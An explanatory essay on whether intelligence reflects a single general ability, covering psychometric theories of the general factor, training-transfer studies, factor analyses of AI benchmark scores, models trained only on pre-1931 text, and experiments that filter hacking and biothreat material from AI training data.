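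Spearman attributed the general factor to a kind of mental energy. Other psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, but after a century of research they still don't agree on the cause. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, point out that there may not be a single cause. The general factor could be like temperature, which makes the readings of many poor thermometers rise and fall together, or like an economic index, which summarises many measurements but doesn't make individual companies succeed.

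The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how correlations could arise without a common cause. In his account, which *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* summarises, each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, chance decides separately how strong each one is in each person, and every test draws on a random 500. Two tests will share about 250 elements, so

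correlation = shared elements / elements per test = 250 / 500 = 0.5

A general factor appears even though no single element affects every test. Arora and Goyal's theory of language models has a similar structure, because each passage of text draws on a random set of skills.

Critics of Thomson argue that some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, although his theory implies that they should draw on few elements. They also say that brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that all the findings behind these criticisms are robust. A modern version of Thomson's theory, process-overlap theory, gives a special role to the processes that control attention and working memory. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a weakness in one of these processes limits performance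 on many tasks, and strength in another can't make up for it. This theory comes closer than Thomson's to describing a core, but it involves several processes.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Abilities could also correlate because each one helps the others develop. A better memory makes it easier to learn new strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), call this mutualism and compare it to the ecology of a lake, where clean water, plants and fish may all support one another. They model the growth of each ability with an equation from ecology:

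dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone (not the Kolmogorov complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula). Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability j. When growth stops, the left side is zero and the equation simplifies to

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limits Kᵢ independently, with an average of 3, and set every link between abilities to 0.05. If all of a person's limits are 3, each ability levels off at 12, because the other 15 abilities add 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 9 to its limit. The abilities correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the results well, although the model contained no common cause.

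The researchers then removed the links and gave each person correlated limits, as a common cause would. The results looked almost the same, so we can't tell which explanation is right from a general factor in test scores alone. Mutualism also doesn't require every ability to help every other, since the correlations stayed positive even when about a fifth of the links were harmful.

Studies of real people offer some support for mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning with abstract patterns, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the data better than a single general factor did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between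 Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. But neither study changed anyone's vocabulary to see what happened to their reasoning, so something else, such as good schooling, might have improved both.

### Does practice in one skill improve others?

Training experiments test causation more directly. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise marking certain kinds of words on printed pages. After one person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, their time for a fixed amount of this work fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and their errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, their total time fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and their errors rose from 15 to 50.

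Even that small gain in speed may not have come from the practice, because eight people who took three similar tests twice, with no training in between, were 5% to 14% faster the second time. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improvement carried over only where two tasks had identical elements, such as looking for the letter s or moving the eyes across a column of the same width. They tested only a few people and called their experiments rough.

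Much larger studies have since come to a similar conclusion. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests, equivalent to 7 or 8 points on a typical IQ scale. But this could be because clever people are more likely to take up chess. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of experiments that trained children and young adolescents in chess, music or working memory (holding and manipulating information for a short time) and then tested other abilities, including mathematics and literacy. Some experiments compared the trained children with an active control group, which did another activity, so that excitement or high expectations would affect both groups. Others used a passive control group, which did nothing special.

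| Training | Average gain in other abilities, all studies | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The gains are in standard deviations. Against active controls, the gain from music would be worth about half an IQ point and the gain from working-memory training less than one point. Near transfer was much larger, as working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group.

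Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, extended the analysis to video games, exercise games and adults. Their data on near and far transfer together covered 21,968 participants. The average far-transfer effect fell from 0.12 to 0.00 after they limited the comparison to active controls and corrected for publication bias. The corrected averages for different kinds of training ranged from −0.03 to 0.02.

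Some researchers reply that an average of zero could hide benefits for certain people. Gobet and Sala answer that training would then have to harm others by a similar amount, which seems unlikely. Other researchers found no important difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala attribute this to a flawed analysis that counted the same experiments more than once and mixed near with far transfer. The wider literature is more mixed than their average suggests. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses of cognitive training, of which ten found significant near transfer and four found significant far transfer. Still, the better-controlled comparisons make a large effect unlikely for the kinds of training studied so far. They don't rule out broader benefits from much longer and more varied training, such as years of school.

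### How a general factor can exist without far transfer

A general factor describes differences between people, whereas a training experiment changes something within a person. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but exercising the arms does not strengthen the legs. If the general factor reflects a common cause such as processing speed, a child could become much better at chess without that cause changing.

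Thomson's account is harder to reconcile with the training results. If practice strengthened all the elements that a task uses, scores on a test that shared half of them should rise about half as much, and far transfer would be common. The account could still be right if practice mostly adds narrow knowledge, and chess provides some evidence of this. Sala and Gobet note that chess experts rely largely on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which don't help with mathematics.

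Mutualism predicts some far transfer, but very little. In the simulation with 16 abilities, if training permanently raises the limit on one ability so that it ends up one point higher, the equations imply that each of the others eventually rises by 0.17 points. The direct effect, before the abilities reinforce one another, is only 0.05 points. If working-memory training raises memory by 0.45 standard deviations, other abilities should therefore gain between 0.02 and 0.08 standard deviations. Sala and Gobet's estimate of 0.05, plus or minus 0.10, is consistent with this, while Gobet and Sala's later average of 0.00 fits the bottom of the range better. So links that are almost too weak to detect in an experiment can produce correlations of 0.5 over a childhood. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues also count mutualism's need for only weak links as an advantage.

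The lack of far transfer in people is poor evidence against a general core in machines. Participants in these experiments already had whatever general abilities humans have, and the experiments tested whether training could add to them. Someone who learns chess and then law may use the same core both times, even if knowing chess doesn't make law easier to learn. A person who learned both quickly would count as intelligent under Chollet's definition, even though the transfer ratio between chess and law would be close to zero.

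Pretraining also has no close equivalent in these studies. A language model starts with random internal numbers, so it has to develop any general abilities during training, whereas a human brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped. Training a pretrained model on mathematics is more like giving a child chess lessons. But this training can change parts of the network that the model also uses to work on contracts, so it could affect other domains more than it would in people, or make the model worse at them.

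A general factor in the benchmark scores of AI models wouldn't show that a core exists either. Overlapping skills could produce the factor, as in Thomson's account, and so could large developers training their models on more of everything. Telling these explanations apart would require experiments that change a model's training in one domain and measure the effect in others.

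## Do benchmark scores show a single underlying ability in AI models?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings across pairs of 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

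Correlations like these led Spearman to propose a general factor in people. Researchers who look for one in AI models nearly always find it, but they disagree about what causes it and how much else the scores reflect.

### Finding the main dimension

Researchers often start with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few new ones. Suppose a large group of models takes three benchmarks, in mathematics, coding and law, and every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7. The analyst first rescales each benchmark so that its scores average 0 and have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3.

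The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give a bigger variance. The three benchmarks are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is

(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 7.2 / 3 = 2.4

The 3 comes from the benchmarks' own variances, and the 6 from the three pairs, each of which counts twice. The sum of the benchmark scores is the first principal component, and it accounts for 2.4 / 3 = 80% of the variance. Two more components split the remaining 0.6 equally and describe contrasts, such as being better at mathematics than at law. The three variances, 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, are called eigenvalues. If the benchmarks were unrelated, all three would be 1.

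In a small dataset, chance alone makes some components larger than others. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis, in which they run the same analysis on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the components from the real data that are larger than the random ones.

### One large component and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component explains about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model scores high on it by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks.

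The second component gives positive weight to office tasks and computer use, and negative weight to video understanding and extremely hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest-scoring all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It was barely larger than chance would produce, but a similar pattern appears in later data. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall level would suggest, although the mathematics gap had nearly closed in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

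Other studies analyse different collections of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collects published scores for well-known models. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025) uses scores on difficult language and reasoning tasks from a leaderboard of open models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses the WILD dataset.

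| Analysis | Data | Share of variance in the largest dimension | Dimensions that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% | 1, and a borderline second |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 1 |
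| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| Kearns | 19 tasks | 72% of the variance the tasks share | 5 |

Most of these shares are larger than the 40–60% that is typical for people. The number of dimensions is much less settled, and depends partly on how strict the test for counting a dimension is. In Zhu's data, the first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for all the others. A second component needed an eigenvalue of about 1.57 to count, nearly two thirds of what was left.

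### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the variation, a single number can summarise a model fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is such a number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

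C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, controls how sharply the score rises as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The formula can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 2, so it should score about 50% on the hard one. Another model took only the hard benchmark and scored 27%, which gives it a capability of 1. In practice, nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

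Ho and colleagues used only 1,324 scores in their fit, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current version. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Ho and colleagues used one number for simplicity, and say it can't fully capture what a model can do. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, their formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. But they fitted the formula to those same scores, so this shows that one number summarises them well, not that it predicts results on new kinds of test.

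*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that the distances on this scale are not real measurements. The formula treats a rise from 27% to 88% as three times as large as a rise from 27% to 50%, but another curve might fit the scores just as well and give different distances. The order of the models would stay much the same. A more serious problem is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If new benchmarks cover a narrower or wider range of ability than old ones, the index could show steady progress while real progress was speeding up or slowing down.

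The index also can't show whether abilities in different domains have improved at different rates. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The mathematics version wouldn't show it even if models had improved at mathematics twice as fast as at everything else.

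### A deep dimension or a contingent one

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a dominant dimension in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. They rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve them all.

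AI history offers examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Correlations can't tell us which world we live in. Suppose that each rescaled benchmark score is

score = √0.7 × shared cause + √0.3 × something specific to the benchmark

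where all the parts are independent and have a variance of 1. Any two scores then correlate at 0.7, and the first component holds 80% of the variance, as in the example above. In the deep world, the shared cause is an ability inside the model. In the contingent world, it could be the developer's budget. A rich company buys more mathematics problems, more code and more legal documents than a poor one, and its model learns each subject separately. The table of scores would look the same, as with the rival explanations of the general factor in people.

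Progress over time can produce the same pattern. Suppose that among models from the same year, coding and law scores are completely unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. But the average score on both benchmarks is 30 in the first year, 50 in the second and 70 in the third. The differences between years add a variance of about 267 to the 100 within each year, so if we pool all the models,

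correlation = 267 / (267 + 100) ≈ 0.73

That happens to match the median from Epoch AI, which warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when they cover models from many different years. One of its benchmarks spans 2019 to 2025.

Removing the effect of release dates shrinks the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's data, the main factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Kearns adjusted for model size instead of release date, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

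The correlations that remain after adjusting for release date could still come from differences in spending, since two models released in the same month may have had very different budgets. The adjustment may also remove too much. If a single ability has improved every year, adjusting for date subtracts that improvement too.

The link with model size is harder to reconcile with the purest version of the contingent world, because a single change, making a model larger, raises scores in many subjects at once. But a larger model learns more from everything in its pretraining data, so size could strengthen thousands of separate skills together, as Arora and Goyal's theory predicts. Such a model would improve in every domain its data covers but might gain very little in others.

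### The choice of tests and models

A collection of benchmarks can also exaggerate the main dimension if many of them test similar things. If nine reasoning benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.9, and a tenth is unrelated to any of them, the first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.2 out of 10. It accounts for 82% of the variance, even though the tenth benchmark measures an independent ability.

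The ADeLe Team, which developed a different way to evaluate AI models, makes this criticism of Epoch AI's analysis, which relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The team also points out that this kind of analysis detects only differences between models. If every model writes grammatical English, grammar won't appear as a dimension, however important it is, and neither will an ability that every model lacks. As models improve, abilities can start or stop distinguishing them, which may explain why studies of different generations of models find different numbers of dimensions.

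The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences. They rate how much of each ability a question requires, then estimate how much of each a model has. For 15 models, these profiles predicted which questions from unseen tasks a model would get right with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't refute a general factor, because all 18 abilities could still rise and fall together.

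### Evidence of narrower abilities

To look for specialisation, Krakauer subtracted the first component and examined what was left. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science then correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, but school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. Krakauer interprets this as a split between reasoning and execution, which the general factor hides.

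The evidence for the split is weak. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, but subtracting the common part itself produces negative correlations. After the subtraction, a model that is above average on some benchmarks must be below average on others. With five benchmarks of roughly equal weight, the average correlation would be about −0.25 for any set of models. The pattern of positive and negative pairs is more informative, but it comes mostly from a second component that accounted for only 7% of the variance among 19 models.

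Krakauer also reports that the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. Specialisation would explain this decline, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, which left little variation to correlate across benchmarks.

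A much larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), finds both a general ability and narrower ones. It examined answers from more than 4,000 open models to individual questions in six benchmarks. It used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers propose several structures in advance and test how well each one reproduces the observed correlations. In the researchers' preferred structure, every answer depends on a general ability and on a separate ability specific to that benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers with an accuracy of 0.95, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.90 for a general ability alone. A structure with six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95 but reproduced the correlations much less well.

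The general ability rose reliably with model size, while most of the specific ones barely changed. Models trained to follow instructions were much better at the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but worse at the one specific to MuSR, the story-based reasoning test. This trade-off shouldn't happen in a purely deep world. However, the estimate for MuSR was unstable. Hardy and colleagues also compared existing models rather than training any, so other differences between the models could explain the trade-off.

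It is also unclear what the narrower abilities are. When the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, some of the more flexible structures still fitted well. Labels such as "reasoning" and "instruction following" therefore describe only part of the variation in scores that the general ability doesn't explain.

Technical choices can change the result as much as the models do. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. An analysis that included size and converted the scores to a logistic scale produced two large factors instead of one dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But converting the scores without including size gave 41% and 37%, so the change of scale was enough to split the factor. When Zhu made a similar conversion on different data, the dominant factor grew to 92%.

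In August 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to four abilities and added human test-takers. The abilities were roughly abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. No single scale can reproduce both human and AI results, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. But the data contained only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything.

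Zhu tested whether extra dimensions improve predictions by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and practical work, a model's average score on the others accounted for 77% of the variation, while three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was larger than chance would explain, but with another family of prediction methods, which were less accurate overall, the extra factors made predictions worse. This result is compatible with Hardy and colleagues' preferred structure. One dimension describes most of the differences between models, and there is some real structure beneath it that researchers can't yet describe consistently.

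### Telling the two worlds apart

Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and practical tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics until, perhaps, it worked on that too. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training tasks for particular industries, which suggests that good training data doesn't raise every ability equally. The training may still transfer, since a developer might buy accounting tasks because they help most with accounting, even if they also help with law.

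One test that Epoch AI proposes is to find an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and check whether the general dimension predicts models' scores on it. It should if the dimension reflects a single underlying ability. But it is hard to know which benchmarks are unusual for a model whose training data is private. The benchmarks that attract attention also tend to be ones the best models do badly on, so testing only well-known unusual benchmarks would make the general dimension look weaker than it is.

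A training experiment would be more decisive. Suppose a developer trains a model only on mathematics and raises its mathematics score by one standard deviation. If the training works entirely through the shared ability in the three-benchmark example, the coding and law scores should also rise by one standard deviation, a transfer ratio of 1. In the contingent world, they wouldn't rise at all. A result in between would measure how much of the general dimension is deep, at least for that kind of training. The opposite experiment would remove a subject from the pretraining data and change nothing else. If a general ability can make up for the missing subject, the model should still do fairly well at it.

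## What can a model do when a subject is missing from its training data?

A model trained only on text from before 1930 can't have memorised the answers to a programming test, because electronic computers didn't exist then. If it writes a working program, it must be relying on more general abilities and on whatever the prompt contains. This assumes that no later text has slipped into the training data.

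*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model of this kind. It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of web pages that includes some computer code.

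### Writing Python from examples

The team tested pairs of historical and modern models, at several levels of training computation, on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one was correct.

The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, though the modern models were weak programmers too, since the chart of results only goes up to about 25%. The historical models' scores rose slowly but steadily with more training computation. But every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

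In Levine and colleagues' best example, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write a function that decodes it. It solved the problem by copying the encoding function and changing one plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions.

It could also be luck. The line of code contains three plus or minus signs, and only one of them gives a correct decoder when flipped. Suppose that a model with no understanding copies the line and flips one sign at random in one attempt out of twenty. Each attempt then has a 1 in 60 chance of being right, and

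chance of at least one success = 1 − (59/60)^100 ≈ 81%

Levine and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 attempts succeeded, which would help to separate understanding from luck. Even if talkie did understand the problem, only the notation was new to the model, not the idea behind it. Julius Caesar used ciphers like this one, and talkie's training data probably includes explanations of how to encode and decode them.

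The historical models' low scores are also hard to interpret because old text has to be scanned from paper, and the scanning software makes mistakes that are unrelated to the subject matter. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained with the same computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The modern twin's training text was therefore cleaner as well as more recent.

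Most of the gap in programming, though, probably comes from missing subject matter rather than poor scans. talkie performed about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, which bad scans should also have harmed. It was further behind on tests of knowledge, but dropping the questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. In a model of this size, a few examples in a prompt don't make up for the missing subject matter.

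### Unfamiliar wording

A model can also fail a test because the wording is unfamiliar, even when it knows the subject. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured this with HellaSwag, a test that asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. They kept the questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the scenes in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". This gave 2,048 rewritten questions.

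| Model | Latest training text | Accuracy, modern wording | Accuracy, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

TypewriterLM is Luo and colleagues' own model, with 7.24 billion parameters. The change for talkie is small enough to be chance, but both older models improved and both modern ones got worse. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2. The rewritten set covered only some of the original questions, so the choice of questions could explain some of the change, but it wouldn't easily explain why the older and modern models moved in opposite directions.

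So a historical model's score on a modern test somewhat underestimates its abilities. A modern model's score may also depend on familiar wording, even on a task as simple as guessing what a cook will do next.

### Did later text leak in?

Levine and colleagues used an automatic classifier to remove documents containing words and phrases that didn't belong in 1930, but it missed some of these documents. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws from the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

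Luo and colleagues tested how much talkie knows about events after its training cutoff by asking it to describe events from a list based on Wikipedia timelines and give the year of each. The version trained for conversation got both the description and the year right for 34.5% of 719 events from before the cutoff, and for none of 1,025 later events. When they ignored the year, it gave some correct information about 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones, or about nine events. The original pretrained version revealed slightly less knowledge of later events, but this is weak evidence that it has none, because it was bad at answering such questions about any period. It got the description and year right for only 2.9% of the earlier events.

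Some leaks come from wrong dates in library catalogues. Luo and colleagues found that their data listed some journals under the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a text from before 1913. Their model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. The data for talkie may have the same flaw.

Leaks like these are a serious problem for testing whether a model can predict history, but they matter less for the programming test, because Python dates from 1991 and a stray volume of political news wouldn't help a model learn it. The list covered only famous events, so the check wouldn't detect a few leaked pages about early computers. Such pages could only have made the programming test easier, and talkie still did badly on it.

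### Teaching the 1930 model to fix software

A developer can also train talkie on many more examples than the few given in a prompt. In the model card for *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports fine-tuning the pretrained version of talkie on 100,000 transcripts of AI agents working on software problems. The model card for *talkie-web-coder* describes the same training for talkie's modern twin. Both models then attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where an agent must fix a real problem in an existing Python project.

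| Starting model | Tasks solved in each run | Average | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, text before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% | ± 0.69 points |
| Modern twin, web text | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% | ± 1.04 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the runs. The two ranges, 3.79% to 5.17% and 4.71% to 6.79%, overlap. The 1930 model's two best runs solved as many tasks as two of the web model's three runs.

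Two models can have overlapping ranges and still differ in ability. The averages differ by 1.27 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.8 to 3.4 points after allowing for the small number of runs. Web pretraining could therefore have done anything from slightly lowering the model's score on these tasks to raising it by three quarters. The interval covers only the randomness in repeated tests of the same two models, and repeating the fine-tuning might change the result more.

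The models' similar scores are only weak evidence that Victorian novels and patents prepare a model for software engineering almost as well as the modern web does, which would mean that most of what pretraining contributes is very general. Both models failed at about 95% of the tasks, so the test could hardly detect a difference between them on harder work. Perhaps twenty or so of the 446 tasks are so easy that any model can solve them once it has learned how to edit a file and submit the result. Web pretraining could help a lot with the rest without enabling the twin to solve them.

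These scores are low even compared with that of a much smaller modern model. ricdomolm reports in the model card for *mini-coder-1.7b* that the model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, scores 18.6% on SWE-bench Verified. It was fine-tuned on 400,000 transcripts, four times as many as the talkie models, and began from a different starting model, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from better pretraining. Still, its score shows that a model smaller than talkie can do several times better than either version, and that the modern twin doesn't represent today's models well.

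Fine-tuning on 100,000 transcripts full of Python added programming to the 1930 model's training data, so this comparison tests whether a model learns a subject faster if its earlier training included that subject. The test with examples in the prompt comes closer to measuring what a model can do without training in the subject.

Larger historical models would give more informative results in both tests. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be small by current standards, and the supply of historical text is fixed.

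### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can study much larger models by deliberately removing a subject from the training data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters released in October 2026. Anyone can download and modify the model, so Moonshot wanted to limit its usefulness to attackers.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general midtraining data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both but kept the general coding tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This is only partly convincing, because someone had put security tasks into the training, even if they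 were meant for defence.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux operating system. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choice. It has three attempts. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The share of the improvement that survived the cuts was

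(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

This may understate the effect of the cuts, because gains are harder to make near the top of a scale. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. On the logistic scale that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the model still kept about 73% of its improvement.

Moonshot ran this test itself, but outside evidence also suggests the remaining skill is considerable. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the released model matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks.

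The most interesting explanation is transfer from general coding. To exploit a flaw in a program, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, and test one idea after another, which is much the same work a programmer does to repair the flaw.

However, hacking was never absent from K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts couldn't affect anything K3 had learned in pretraining. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and further reinforcement learning on general coding may have made its existing abilities more reliable. Researchers could test for this by giving K3 a hundred attempts at each task instead of three.

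The filter may also have missed relevant material, because security is hard to separate from careful programming. Fixing a memory error, for example, often removes a vulnerability that an attacker could use. A developer who removed everything useful to hackers would probably have to remove much ordinary programming material too.

### Removing biology text before pretraining

A stricter experiment removes the subject from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of their pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using questions on related biology. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about these topics, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

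The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after pretraining. This makes sense if safeguards added later mostly teach a model not to use what it knows. A little more training can undo that, whereas a model that never learned the material has to learn it from the beginning.

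However, the filtered models could still use the relevant information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. They lacked the facts but could read a technical passage and draw conclusions from it.

The contrast with Kimi doesn't show that biology is easier to remove than hacking, because the experiments differed in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues filtered before pretraining, while Moonshot filtered after it. If Moonshot had also filtered K3's original data, the hacking score might have fallen much further. Kimi is also about 400 times larger than the biology models and had far more practice at solving long problems.

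### Missing facts and missing skills

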